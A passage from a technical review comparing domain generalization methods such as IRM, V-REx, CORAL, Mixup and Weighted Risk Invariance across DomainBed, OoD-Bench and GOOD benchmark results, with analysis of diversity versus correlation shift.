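The other study, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), gives ResNet-50 results for PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. ERM averages 59.8%, the same as in the published DomainBed results for these datasets. But CORAL averages 58.1%, compared with 61.0% in DomainBed, and IRM averages 52.2%, compared with 57.3%. CORAL is still well ahead of IRM but is now behind ERM. In the same table, ERM averages 61.9% with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. DeiT-S is more accurate than ResNet-50 on three of the datasets but 5.2 points less accurate on Terra Incognita, so a newer network does not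 help with every kind of domain.

Many recent papers reuse published results for the older methods instead of training them again. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), for example, reprints the published DomainBed figures for PACS and VLCS. The averages for ERM, IRM and V-REx in Vuong and colleagues' table also match the published DomainBed results. Agreement between such papers is therefore not independent evidence of how the methods rank.

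*High-Rate Mixout* (2025) compares against only one method that learns invariant features, CORAL, which it describes as the strongest of them. Its other comparisons are mostly with ERM and with methods that combine several trained networks, which it describes as generally more accurate than ERM.

Networks pretrained on much larger collections leave little room for any method to improve accuracy on some of these datasets. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained with pooled ERM reaches 98.6% on PACS using features from the largest version of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. With DINOv2, which learns from images alone, average accuracy rises from 87.6% for the small version to 96.1% for the large one. The paper's own method, which adds information about the domain, helps less as the networks get larger.

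These networks can have high average accuracy and still fail on some images. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how closely CLIP matched each test image to its correct label before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned CLIP on the training domains with recent domain generalisation methods. Accuracy was close to perfect on images with a strong initial match and could be almost zero on those with a weak one. This initial match predicted accuracy much better than whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking image. All the methods they tested did poorly on the weakly matched images, and the newest did no better there than older ones.

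## The same image datasets with fixed features: the Weighted Risk Invariance comparison

DomainBed trains the whole network, so a method's score depends both on the features it learns and on the classifier it builds from them. Wong and colleagues compared eight methods on five of the same datasets while keeping the features fixed, mainly to save computation. The eight methods are ERM, the four non-causal methods, IRM, V-REx and their own method, Weighted Risk Invariance (WRI). They proceeded as follows:

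1. For each test domain, train a ResNet-50 with ERM on the other domains, so that it produces 32 or 64 features per image.
2. Compute these features once for every image.
3. With each method, train a small classifier with one hidden layer on the features for 500 steps.
4. Choose hyperparameters by oracle selection and average the test accuracy over five random seeds.

The seeds change the classifier's training but not the features, so the standard errors leave out the variation that retraining the ResNet-50 would add.

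### Are the features from ERM sufficient?

The case for fixed features comes from Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains, froze its features and trained a linear classifier on labelled images from the training domains and the test domain. They call this "cheating", although they measured accuracy on other images from the test domain. The classifier beat the best existing methods by about 10 to 15%. It was usually close to a whole network trained on all the domains, but about 5% behind on a few domains. Features from pretraining alone did not work as well, so fine-tuning with ERM had improved them.

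The experiment shows that the features contain enough information to classify images from the test domain, but not that a method can find the right classifier without test labels. The cheating classifier uses those labels to learn which features to rely on. The result may not fully apply to Wong and colleagues' setup, because a ResNet-50 normally produces 2,048 features rather than 32 or 64. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) adds that if ERM learns a useful feature poorly, later training with another method can hardly recover it.

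Fixed features also leave part of each method untested. IRM cannot learn a new representation of the image, and Mixup blends feature vectors instead of images. Wong and colleagues set the trainable representation Φ to the identity, which passes the fixed features on unchanged. If they did this for CORAL too, its penalty was constant and it trained exactly as ERM did.

Better features could matter more than any of these methods. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, linear ERM scores 95.0% on PACS even with the small version of CLIP, about ten points above the best result in Wong and colleagues' comparison.

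### Invariant covariate shift

WRI addresses what Wong and colleagues call *invariant covariate shift*. Invariant features, such as smoking in their hospital example, become more or less common, but their relation to the label stays the same. Ordinary covariate shift is a stronger assumption because it requires the distribution of the label given all the inputs, including the spurious ones, to stay the same.

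A shift of this kind can change a predictor's error even if the predictor ignores every spurious feature. *GRIT* (2025) divides the risk in a new domain into the risk on the training distribution, a term for changes in how often stable features occur, and a term for changes in how unstable features behave. Ignoring the unstable features removes only the last term.

This causes trouble for V-REx, which looks for equal losses. Wong and colleagues demonstrate it with a modified Colored MNIST. They flip the labels of the digits 0, 1, 5 and 6 with probability 5%, and those of the other digits with probability 25%. They then put 65% of the cleaner digits in the first training domain, 5% in the second and 30% in the test domain, and add noisier digits until all three domains are the same size. If all ten digits are equally common, the cleaner ones make up 78%, 6% and 36% of the three domains. With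 the colour rates of the original Colored MNIST, the error rates are then as follows:

| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from shape | 9% | 24% | 18% |
| Predict from colour | 20% | 10% | 90% |

The colour rule's training error varies less between domains and is lower on average, so both parts of the V-REx objective favour it. Wong and colleagues measured the penalties on a simplified version whose only inputs are the digit's value and its colour. The V-REx penalty was 0.0011 for the digit rule and 0.0004 for the colour rule. Without the shift, it was zero for the digit rule and 0.0054 for the colour rule.

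In the toxin example, V-REx failed because the label was noisier in one domain. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses a similar linear model. If only the label's noise varies, the best rule with equal losses across domains uses the effect of the label and ignores its cause. If the noise in the effect varies too, no rule has equal losses. In the modified Colored MNIST, by contrast, each digit is equally noisy in every domain, and a difference in the mix of digits between domains is enough to make V-REx fail.

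IRM does not require equal losses, and in theory it still finds the invariant predictor with unlimited data. But its penalty averages the gradient over a whole domain before squaring it. Suppose a classifier violates invariance on only 1% of the examples, where the derivative averages 1, and the derivative averages zero elsewhere. The domain average is then 0.01, which adds only 0.0001 to the penalty. If individual derivatives have a standard deviation of about 1, it takes about 40,000 examples for that average to reach twice its standard error. In a simulation with a large shift, Wong and colleagues found that IRM kept selecting spurious classifiers as the amount of data grew, while WRI quickly found an invariant one.

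### The WRI penalty

WRI compares losses as V-REx does, but first reweights the examples so that the invariant features count equally in each pair of domains:

minimise over f: Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + λ Σ_{i≠j} [ Rⁱʲ(f) − Rʲⁱ(f) ]²

Rⁱʲ(f) is the average of p_j(x_inv) · ℓ(f(x), y) over domain i, where ℓ is the loss on one example and p_j(x_inv) is the density of its invariant features in domain j. The weight of the penalty is λ. An example from domain i counts more if its invariant features are common in domain j, and an example from domain j counts more if its invariant features are common in domain i. Each value of the invariant features therefore gets the same total weight, p_i · p_j, in Rⁱʲ(f) and Rʲⁱ(f).

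For the modified Colored MNIST, we can treat "cleaner digit" and "noisier digit" as the two values of the invariant feature and use error rates as losses. For the shape rule, the first weighted loss is

0.78 · 0.06 · 0.05 + 0.22 · 0.94 · 0.25 = 0.054

The second weighted loss contains the same factors in a different order, so it is also 0.054 and the penalty is zero. For the colour rule, the weighted losses are 0.051 and 0.025, so WRI penalises that rule.

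Wong and colleagues prove that any predictor that ignores spurious features has equal weighted losses across domains. They prove the converse for linear regression if there are more training domains than spurious features and the domains differ in sufficiently varied ways. The second condition holds with probability 1 if the weights are ratios of densities. For other weights, including the plain densities that WRI uses, they only conjecture that it holds. WRI therefore needs about as many domains as IRM in Rosenfeld and colleagues' earlier analysis.

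WRI also needs the density of the invariant features, but identifying those features is the problem it is meant to solve. In practice, the algorithm alternates between updating the classifier and updating the density estimates, keeping the other fixed each time. Densities near zero would make the penalty vanish for any classifier, so an extra term, the average negative log density, discourages them. Wong and colleagues give no guarantee that this procedure converges to an invariant predictor. However, in a test with one invariant and one spurious feature, the weight on the spurious feature went to zero even though they used the joint density of both features.

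### Results with a known shift

The table gives test accuracy on the modified Colored MNIST, both with the same mix of digits in every domain and with the shifted mix. Wong and colleagues again used oracle selection.

| Method | Same mix of digits | Shifted mix |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 ± 2.3% | 51.1 ± 0.9% |
| IRM | 67.2 ± 2.7% | 61.3 ± 4.7% |
| V-REx | 67.4 ± 2.3% | 58.2 ± 2.3% |
| WRI | 75.1 ± 2.9% | 74.7 ± 3.8% |

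WRI's score hardly changes, while V-REx loses 9.2 points, or nearly three standard errors. IRM loses 5.9 points, but its results vary so much that this is only about one standard error. A classifier that used shape perfectly would score about 82% on the shifted version, so WRI is still about seven points below that. The test supports WRI over the older causally motivated methods, but it provides no evidence about the non-causal ones because it did not include GroupDRO, Mixup, MLDG or CORAL.

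A second simulation gives weaker support. It has ten invariant and ten spurious features, five classes and four training domains. When the invariant features had the same distribution in every domain, WRI scored 55.9% and V-REx 52.5%. As Wong and colleagues moved the domains' averages apart, which is the shift WRI was designed for, the gap closed, and at the largest distance V-REx scored 56.8% and WRI 56.1%. This may be because distant domains share few values of the invariant features, and where they share none, the WRI penalty is zero and the method reduces to ERM.

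They also made the spurious features increasingly consistent across the training domains and reversed their relation to the label in the test domain. When the spurious features were most consistent, ERM, IRM, V-REx and WRI all scored between 29.9% and 30.9%.

### Results on the five image datasets

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average | Without DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
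| Mixup | 76.6 | 85.0 | 66.1 | 52.3 | 33.1 | 62.6 | 70.0 |
| CORAL | 76.5 | 85.1 | 65.0 | 51.8 | 33.5 | 62.5 | 69.6 |
| WRI | 77.0 | 85.2 | 64.5 | 52.7 | 32.8 | 62.5 | 69.9 |
| ERM | 76.5 | 84.7 | 64.5 | 51.2 | 33.5 | 62.0 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | 77.0 | 84.8 | 65.1 | 51.3 | 30.9 | 61.9 | 69.6 |
| V-REx | 76.7 | 84.8 | 64.6 | 52.2 | 26.6 | 61.0 | 69.6 |
| MLDG | 75.8 | 82.3 | 64.8 | 48.3 | 33.0 | 60.8 | 67.8 |
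| IRM | 76.7 | 84.7 | 63.8 | 52.8 | 22.7 | 60.1 | 69.5 |

Mixup has the highest average, but its 0.1-point lead over CORAL and WRI is too small to be meaningful. Its lead over ERM is clearer and comes mostly from OfficeHome, where it beats ERM in all four domains. Mixup also led ERM on OfficeHome in DomainBed, so this advantage does not seem to require blending whole images.

IRM's last place comes entirely from DomainNet, where it is 10.8 points behind ERM. This lowers its five-dataset average by about 2.2 points, which is more than its average deficit to ERM. On the other four datasets, IRM and V-REx both average slightly more than ERM, and IRM has the highest accuracy of any method on Terra Incognita. Even with DomainNet included, IRM's position below MLDG is uncertain, because its DomainNet result has a standard error of 2.8 points.

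Without DomainNet, MLDG is last by a wide margin. It scores 72.2% on the sketches in PACS, compared with 80.2% for ERM, and 44.7% at one Terra Incognita location, compared with 50.3%. In DomainBed its average was close to ERM's, so MLDG may perform poorly when only a small classifier is trained, though Wong and colleagues did not test this.

The causally motivated methods therefore do not rank consistently above or below the others in the table. With DomainNet and MLDG excluded, the methods differ by only 0.8 points, and WRI, a causally motivated method, ranks second.

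### What could explain IRM's result on DomainNet

IRM's accuracy is lower than ERM's by a similar proportion, 29% to 34%, in each of the six test domains. This looks more like a general failure to learn the task than a failure on one kind of picture.

IRM also did badly on DomainNet when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained the whole network. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested that IRM might learn worse features or be harder to optimise in a deep network. Worse features cannot explain the result here, because all the methods used the same ones. The depth of the trained network cannot explain it either, although *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* cites evidence that many IRM variants do poorly in large, deep models.

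Fixed features alone do not cause the problem either. With a linear classifier on frozen features, Rosenfeld and colleagues averaged 42.0% on DomainNet with IRM and 40.1% with ERM. A version of ERM that gives less weight to larger domains averaged 41.9% and was within 0.2 points of IRM on every test domain, so IRM's gain probably came from balancing the domains rather than from its invariance penalty.

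Their own method, DARE, improved more on another dataset, OfficeHome, where it averaged 69.2% compared with 66.0% for ERM. DARE rescales each domain's features to have the same covariance and requires that a domain's average features do not favour any class.

The most plausible remaining explanation for IRM's low score is that its penalty conflicts with the classification loss and that short training makes the conflict worse. This is a conjecture, but three pieces of evidence support it.

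*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) shows on Colored MNIST that IRMv1's performance depends heavily on the penalty weight and on how long the network trains before the penalty takes full effect. Wong and colleagues shortened this period to 50 steps by default. They also shortened a similar delay in V-REx. V-REx's performance also fell on DomainNet.

Second, 500 steps are few for DomainNet. With DomainBed's default batches of 32 images per domain, they cover the PACS training images about eight times but only about a fifth of the DomainNet training images. ERM also trained for 500 steps, so short training cannot be the whole explanation. However, IRM nearly matched ERM on DomainNet in Yu and colleagues' longer re-run.

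Third, a strong penalty can hold back a classifier that is still unsure. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) finds from the gradient for a single example that a large λ keeps predicted probabilities away from the extremes. With two classes, the IRMv1 penalty for one example is [k/(1 + eᵏ)]², where k is large when the prediction is confidently right. The penalty is zero at k = 0, peaks at k ≈ 1.28, where the correct class has a probability of 78%, and then falls. Below the peak, it pushes the prediction towards 50%. At λ = 100, DomainBed's default, an example that starts at k = 0 gets stuck at about 50.2%. Real training averages over many examples, so the effect is less extreme, but a classifier that has seen few examples of each of 345 classes is more likely to be below the peak when the penalty takes effect.

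*Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) compared ERM, GroupDRO, Mixup and IRM on VLCS and found that driving the IRM penalty very low did not produce good test accuracy. Mixup had a much higher IRM penalty than ERM but about the same accuracy.

Oracle selection should have limited the damage by choosing a setting with a weak penalty. If Wong and colleagues kept DomainBed's range for λ, one in six random settings had λ below 1. Their search may have included too few settings, or those with a weak penalty may have had unsuitable learning rates. One could test whether the conflict between the penalty and the loss is the cause by training IRM on the same features for more steps, with a longer delay before the full penalty.

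## Results sorted by kind of shift: OoD-Bench and the GOOD graph benchmark

IRM did well on Colored MNIST and badly on DomainNet, so the best method may depend on how the test domain differs from the training domains. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of difference and compares sixteen methods, including ERM, on datasets of each kind. In *diversity shift*, the test domain contains features that never appear in training, such as a new drawing style. In *correlation shift*, the same features appear in training and test, but their relation to the label changes, as with colour in Colored MNIST.

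In theory, the causally motivated penalties should help mainly with correlation shift, because the training domains contain no information about features that appear only in the test domain. CORAL might do better under diversity shift, because it pushes the network to drop features whose distribution differs between domains, such as drawing style.

### Measuring the two shifts

Ye and colleagues assume that the causal features determine the label in the same way in every domain. Their formulas concern the non-causal features z, which have distribution p in training and q in the test domain. S is the set of z values that occur in only one of the two distributions, and T is the set of values that occur in both.

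D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

Both measures lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution.

Suppose all training images are photographs, and the test domain has 70% photographs and 30% sketches. Only sketches belong to S, so the diversity shift is ½ · 0.3 = 0.15. If the test domain has only sketches, photographs belong to S as well, and the diversity shift is ½ · (1 + 1) = 1.

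A version of Colored MNIST with one training domain and one test domain illustrates correlation shift. Colour disagrees with the label for 10% of training images and 90% of test images. Half the images are red in both domains, so the diversity shift is zero. The probability that a red image has label 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the probability that it has label 0 rises from 0.1 to 0.9. These changes add up to 1.6, as do those for green images. The correlation shift is therefore ½ · (0.5 · 1.6 + 0.5 · 1.6) = 0.8.

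In real images z is unknown, so Ye and colleagues estimate the two shifts with a neural network:

1. Draw equal numbers of images from the training and test distributions, with the same balance of classes in each.
2. Train a network to predict which of the two an image comes from, given the image and its label.
3. Estimate how densely the network's learned features are distributed in training and in test, both overall and within each class.
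4. Assign feature values with a density near zero in either distribution to S and the rest to T, then approximate the two integrals by random sampling.

Colour alone does not reveal which domain a Colored MNIST image comes from, so the network also needs the label. A red image with label 1, for example, is common in training but rare in the test domain. Invariant features don't help tell the domains apart, so training does little to make the network learn them.

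Ye and colleagues checked the method by varying how often colour disagrees with the label in the test domain. For rates of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, the formula gives correlation shifts of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The estimates were somewhat low but in the right order, at 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00. When the test digits were blue, a colour absent from training, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93 and the correlation shift 0.00.

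Most of the benchmark datasets have almost entirely one kind of shift. PACS has an estimated diversity shift of 0.81 and no correlation shift. NICO, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, has both kinds, with a correlation shift of 0.24 and a diversity shift of 0.11. Estimating these shifts requires labelled test images, so researchers cannot use the estimates to choose a method for an unseen domain.

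### Results under diversity shift

Ye and colleagues used a ResNet-18, with twenty random hyperparameter settings per method and three repetitions. They chose settings by training-domain validation on PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita. For Camelyon17, which contains images of tissue from different hospitals, they used a validation set from outside the training and test domains. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

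| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 | Average | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 63.3 ± 0.2 | 42.6 ± 0.9 | 94.7 ± 0.1 | 70.5 | 0 |
| IRM | 81.1 ± 0.3 | 63.0 ± 0.2 | 42.0 ± 1.8 | 95.0 ± 0.4 | 70.3 | −1 |
| V-REx | 81.8 ± 0.1 | 63.5 ± 0.1 | 40.7 ± 0.7 | 94.1 ± 0.3 | 70.0 | −1 |
| CORAL | 81.6 ± 0.6 | 63.8 ± 0.3 | 38.3 ± 0.7 | 94.2 ± 0.3 | 69.5 | 0 |
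| Mixup | 79.8 ± 0.6 | 63.3 ± 0.5 | 39.8 ± 0.3 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 69.4 | −2 |
| GroupDRO | 80.4 ± 0.3 | 63.2 ± 0.2 | 36.8 ± 1.1 | 95.2 ± 0.2 | 68.9 | −1 |
| MLDG | 73.0 ± 0.4 | 52.4 ± 0.2 | 27.4 ± 2.0 | 91.2 ± 0.4 | 61.0 | −4 |

Both causally motivated methods have a higher average than all four non-causal methods, the opposite of what one would expect under diversity shift. But CORAL has a higher ranking score than IRM. To compute this score, a method gets +1 for each of the four datasets where its accuracy is above ERM's by more than ERM's error bar, −1 for each where it is below by more than that, and 0 otherwise, and these values are summed.

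This rule ignores the size of a difference. CORAL's gain of 0.1 points on PACS, where ERM's error bar is 0.0, counts as +1, and its loss of 4.3 points on Terra Incognita counts as −1. Its gain on OfficeHome and its loss on Camelyon17 also cancel, so its total is 0. IRM's total is −1 because it loses 0.4 points on PACS and 0.3 on OfficeHome, gains 0.3 on Camelyon17 and stays within ERM's error bar on Terra Incognita.

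Neither measure shows a clear difference between the two. IRM's 0.8-point lead in the average is about 1.5 standard errors and comes entirely from Terra Incognita. On the other three datasets, CORAL averages 79.9%, ERM and V-REx 79.8%, IRM 79.7%, GroupDRO 79.6% and Mixup 79.2%. CORAL's large deficit on Terra Incognita did not appear in the first DomainBed release, where CORAL was only 0.8 points behind ERM.

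MLDG's result also looks specific to this study. MLDG is 10.9 points behind ERM on OfficeHome here, but it was 0.7 points ahead in DomainBed's first release. Such a large change on the same dataset suggests a problem with the implementation or tuning rather than a weakness under diversity shift.

### Results under correlation shift

The correlation-shift comparison uses Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO. In CelebA, a dataset of portraits, hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious attribute. In NICO, the network must distinguish animals from vehicles. Each class appears with certain backgrounds in training, such as forest or snow, and mostly with the opposite ones in the test domain. Ye and colleagues used oracle selection for Colored MNIST and CelebA, and a separate validation domain for NICO.

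| Method | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Average | Without Colored MNIST | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 60.2 ± 2.4 | 85.4 ± 1.2 | 73.3 ± 2.1 | 73.0 | 79.4 | 0 |
| V-REx | 56.3 ± 1.9 | 87.3 ± 0.2 | 71.5 ± 2.3 | 71.7 | 79.4 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | 32.5 ± 0.2 | 87.5 ± 1.1 | 71.0 ± 0.4 | 63.7 | 79.3 | +1 |
| ERM | 29.9 ± 0.9 | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 63.1 | 79.7 | 0 |
| Mixup | 27.6 ± 1.8 | 87.5 ± 0.5 | 72.5 ± 1.5 | 62.5 | 80.0 | −1 |
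| CORAL | 30.0 ± 0.5 | 86.3 ± 0.5 | 70.8 ± 1.0 | 62.4 | 78.6 | −1 |
| MLDG | 32.7 ± 1.1 | 85.4 ± 1.3 | 66.6 ± 2.4 | 61.6 | 76.0 | −1 |

The averages here for CORAL, Mixup and MLDG are the means of each method's three accuracies. *OoD-Bench* prints lower averages, which do not match the accuracies in its own columns.

IRM and V-REx lead the non-causal methods by at least eight points on average, as the theory predicts, but the lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the two photographic datasets, Mixup has the highest average, and both causally motivated methods are slightly below ERM. The ranking score again hides the size of the differences, so IRM's gain of 30.3 points on Colored MNIST and its loss of 1.8 points on CelebA cancel out in it.

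### The effect of the selection rule

The two *OoD-Bench* tables differ in model selection as well as in the kind of shift. *OoD-Bench* used training-domain validation for three of the four diversity-shift datasets, but oracle selection for two of the three correlation-shift datasets. In DomainBed, IRM and V-REx lost their advantage on Colored MNIST under training-domain validation.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested the same methods under correlation shift with training-domain validation. The five datasets were Colored MNIST and four others of the same type, two with simple synthetic shapes and two from CelebA. Average accuracy across them was 52.7% for ERM, 52.9% for IRM and CORAL, 53.0% for V-REx, 53.1% for Mixup, and 53.2% for GroupDRO and MLDG. In the worst test domain, where the spurious relation reverses, all seven methods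 averaged between 14% and 16%.

They then changed only the validation set. A network first learns the spurious features by predicting an image's domain from the image and its label, much as in the *OoD-Bench* estimate. For each validation image, the procedure finds another with similar spurious features but a different label, and adds both to a new validation set. The spurious features predict the label much less well in this set, although all its images come from the training domains.

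The table gives accuracy in the reversed domain with ordinary and balanced validation. DSprites contains synthetic shapes. The CelebA task is to recognise beards, with hats as the spurious feature.

| Method | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, balanced | DSprites, ordinary | DSprites, balanced | CelebA beards, ordinary | CelebA beards, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 30.7 ± 1.1% | 13.8% | 35.1 ± 2.2% | 16.8% | 37.4 ± 1.6% |
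| IRM | 10.2% | 40.1 ± 5.2% | 14.5% | 50.1 ± 7.7% | 20.4% | 47.4 ± 4.1% |
| V-REx | 10.2% | 49.9 ± 5.0% | 13.8% | 52.3 ± 7.9% | 19.2% | 46.8 ± 2.3% |
| CORAL | 9.9% | 33.2 ± 0.7% | 13.8% | 28.8 ± 2.2% | 17.7% | 47.3 ± 1.9% |

Balanced validation restores much of the advantage of IRM and V-REx on the two synthetic datasets without using test data. V-REx leads CORAL by about three standard errors on both. But on the CelebA photographs, CORAL does as well as the causally motivated methods. Li, Wu and colleagues did not repeat this test with GroupDRO, Mixup or MLDG.

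When the training batches were balanced in the same way, the differences nearly disappeared. On Colored MNIST, ERM reached 69.7% in the reversed domain, V-REx 68.3%, CORAL 68.0% and IRM 67.6%. Balancing removes most of the spurious relation from the training data, so an invariance penalty has little left to correct.

The benefit of pretraining depended much more on the kind of shift. Li, Wu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from a large version of CLIP and compared it with a ResNet-50 trained with ERM. CLIP raised accuracy from 66.5% to 88.3% on OfficeHome, but average accuracy barely changed on Colored MNIST (51.5% and 52.5%) or on the CelebA beard task (52.0% and 53.8%). Better features make unfamiliar styles easier to recognise, but the classifier can still rely on hats if they predict the label in training.

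### How GOOD separates the shifts

*OoD-Bench* compares different datasets, so any difference between its tables could come from the datasets rather than from the shift. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by creating both kinds of shift from the same data. It covers eleven graph datasets. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and chemical bonds in a molecule.

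GOOD distinguishes *covariate shift*, in which the input distribution P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not, from *concept shift*, in which P(Y | X) changes. To create these shifts, Gui and colleagues choose a feature that should not determine the label. In GOOD-HIV, where the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV replication, the feature is either the molecule's scaffold (its basic two-dimensional structure) or its number of atoms.

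- For covariate shift, they sort the molecules by scaffold and put different scaffolds in the training, validation and test sets. This resembles diversity shift.
- For concept shift, they select molecules so that certain scaffolds tend to go with certain labels in training but not in the test set. This resembles correlation shift.

GOOD does not perfectly separate covariate shift from concept shift. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that creating a relation between scaffold and label also changes P(X), so their concept splits include some covariate shift. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) objects that the intended shifts can be created properly only in synthetic graphs or by adding synthetic features to real ones.

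There are 17 covariate-shift splits and 17 concept-shift splits. Gui and colleagues chose hyperparameters on a validation set with its own shift, so training-domain validation cannot explain a poor result for IRM here. They tested IRM, V-REx, GroupDRO, CORAL and a version of Mixup adapted to graphs, but not MLDG. Counting from their results, each method beat ERM on this many splits:

| Method | Covariate shift (of 17) | Concept shift (of 17) |
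|---|---|---|
| IRM | 5 | 8 |
| V-REx | 9 | 12 |
| GroupDRO | 11 | 11 |
| CORAL | 8 | 10 |
| Mixup | 6 | 4 |

IRM and V-REx did somewhat better under concept shift, as the theory predicts, but so did CORAL. If each comparison with ERM were a coin flip, the difference between two counts of wins would have a standard deviation of about 2.9, so an increase of three is weak evidence. V-REx had the best result of all ten methods on seven splits, five of them covariate-shift splits.

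IRM's best result supports the theory. It comes from GOOD-SST2, a dataset of sentences represented as grammar trees, with sentence length as the irrelevant feature. Under concept shift, IRM scored 77.5%, ERM scored 72.4%, and the other four methods scored between 71.9% and 73.3%. Under covariate shift on the same dataset, IRM scored 79.9%, below ERM's 81.3%.

### GOOD's later results

GOOD's *Leaderboard* gives newer results for three datasets, with a wider hyperparameter search and ten runs per method. GOOD-Motif consists of synthetic graphs in which a small motif, such as a house shape, determines the label. The irrelevant feature is either the larger base graph attached to the motif or its size. GOOD-CMNIST turns coloured digits into graphs.

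The HIV scores are areas under the ROC curve, where random guessing gives 50, and the others are accuracies in per cent. Standard deviations across runs are in brackets, and are about three times the standard error of a ten-run mean.

| Split | ERM | IRM | V-REx | GroupDRO | CORAL | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV scaffold, covariate | 69.55 (2.39) | 70.17 (2.78) | 69.34 (3.54) | 68.15 (2.84) | 70.69 (2.25) | 70.65 (1.86) |
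| HIV scaffold, concept | 72.48 (1.26) | 71.78 (1.37) | 72.21 (1.42) | 71.48 (1.27) | 72.96 (1.06) | 71.89 (1.73) |
| HIV size, covariate | 59.19 (2.29) | 59.94 (1.59) | 58.49 (2.28) | 57.75 (2.86) | 59.39 (2.90) | 59.11 (3.11) |
| HIV size, concept | 61.91 (2.29) | underfitted | 61.21 (2.00) | 59.77 (1.95) | 60.29 (2.50) | 62.80 (2.43) |
| Motif base, covariate | 63.80 (10.36) | 59.93 (11.46) | 66.53 (4.04) | 61.96 (8.27) | 66.23 (9.01) | 69.67 (5.86) |
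| Motif base, concept | 81.31 (0.69) | 80.37 (0.80) | 81.34 (0.75) | 81.00 (0.60) | 81.47 (0.49) | 77.64 (0.58) |
| Motif size, covariate | 53.46 (4.08) | 53.68 (4.11) | 54.47 (3.42) | 51.69 (2.22) | 53.71 (2.75) | 51.31 (2.56) |
| Motif size, concept | 70.83 (0.79) | 70.15 (0.64) | 70.58 (1.16) | 70.35 (0.40) | 70.52 (0.59) | 68.21 (0.89) |
| CMNIST colour, covariate | 27.82 (3.24) | 29.04 (2.10) | 27.65 (2.31) | 29.23 (2.12) | 29.47 (3.15) | 28.30 (1.74) |
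| CMNIST colour, concept | 42.90 (0.67) | 42.73 (0.71) | 43.22 (0.64) | 43.33 (0.67) | 42.98 (0.59) | 40.70 (0.56) |

No method beats ERM by as much as two standard errors on any of these splits. On the HIV scaffold split with covariate shift, CORAL leads IRM by 0.52 points, about half a standard error. In the original study, V-REx and GroupDRO scored above ERM on that split, and CORAL, Mixup and IRM scored below it. In the newer results, V-REx and GroupDRO score below ERM, and the other three score above it.

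IRM's results go against the theory. It does better than ERM on four of the five covariate-shift splits but worse on every concept-shift split where it has a score. Most of these differences are small, but on the Motif base split with concept shift, IRM trails ERM by nearly three standard errors.

The kind of shift affects Mixup most clearly. Under concept shift, Mixup scores 2.2 to 3.7 points below ERM on the Motif and CMNIST splits, and each gap is at least seven standard errors. Under covariate shift, it has no clear disadvantage on these datasets. On GOOD-HIV, however, Mixup is close to ERM under both shifts.

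The design of GOOD may explain why IRM gains so little under concept shift. Gui and colleagues made the spurious relations similar across the training domains so that mixing the domains would not weaken those relations. In the Motif base split, each motif appears with a particular base graph 99%, 97% and 95% of the time in the three training domains, and the relation disappears in the test set. IRM depends on variation between training domains, and here there is little. The motif also determines the label completely, and Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues showed that IRM's constraint can fail to exclude spurious features in that case.

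DIR, a causally motivated method for graphs, is designed to find the part of a graph that causes the label. Whether it beat ERM depended on the dataset. With concept shift, it scored 74.39 on the HIV size split, compared with 61.91 for ERM, but 28.71 on the CMNIST split, compared with 42.90 for ERM.

### How well the kind of shift predicts the winner

Knowing whether a dataset has diversity or correlation shift is not enough to predict which family will do better. Under correlation shift, IRM and V-REx have a large advantage only on Colored MNIST and similar synthetic tasks, and only if relying on the spurious feature does not improve validation performance. Under diversity shift, the two families perform about equally if Terra Incognita and MLDG's unusual results are excluded. Ye and colleagues consider it unclear whether the methods follow any consistent pattern across datasets with the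 same dominant shift.

Two larger studies also varied the shift within the same dataset. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods, including IRM, CORAL and Mixup. They varied three conditions, which were a spurious correlation, attribute values rare in training, and attribute values absent from it. The best method changed with the dataset and the shift, and they found no easy way to choose one in advance. Pretraining and data augmentation often helped.

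Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) extended this design to combinations of the three shifts in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, with 26 methods and more than 100,000 models. They found that methods that help with one kind of shift tend to help with the others, even when designed for only one. If this holds generally, sorting datasets by shift should rarely change which of two methods does better. Standard image augmentations did best overall. The study included IRM and GroupDRO but not V-REx, Mixup, MLDG or plain CORAL, so it tests only part of the comparison here.

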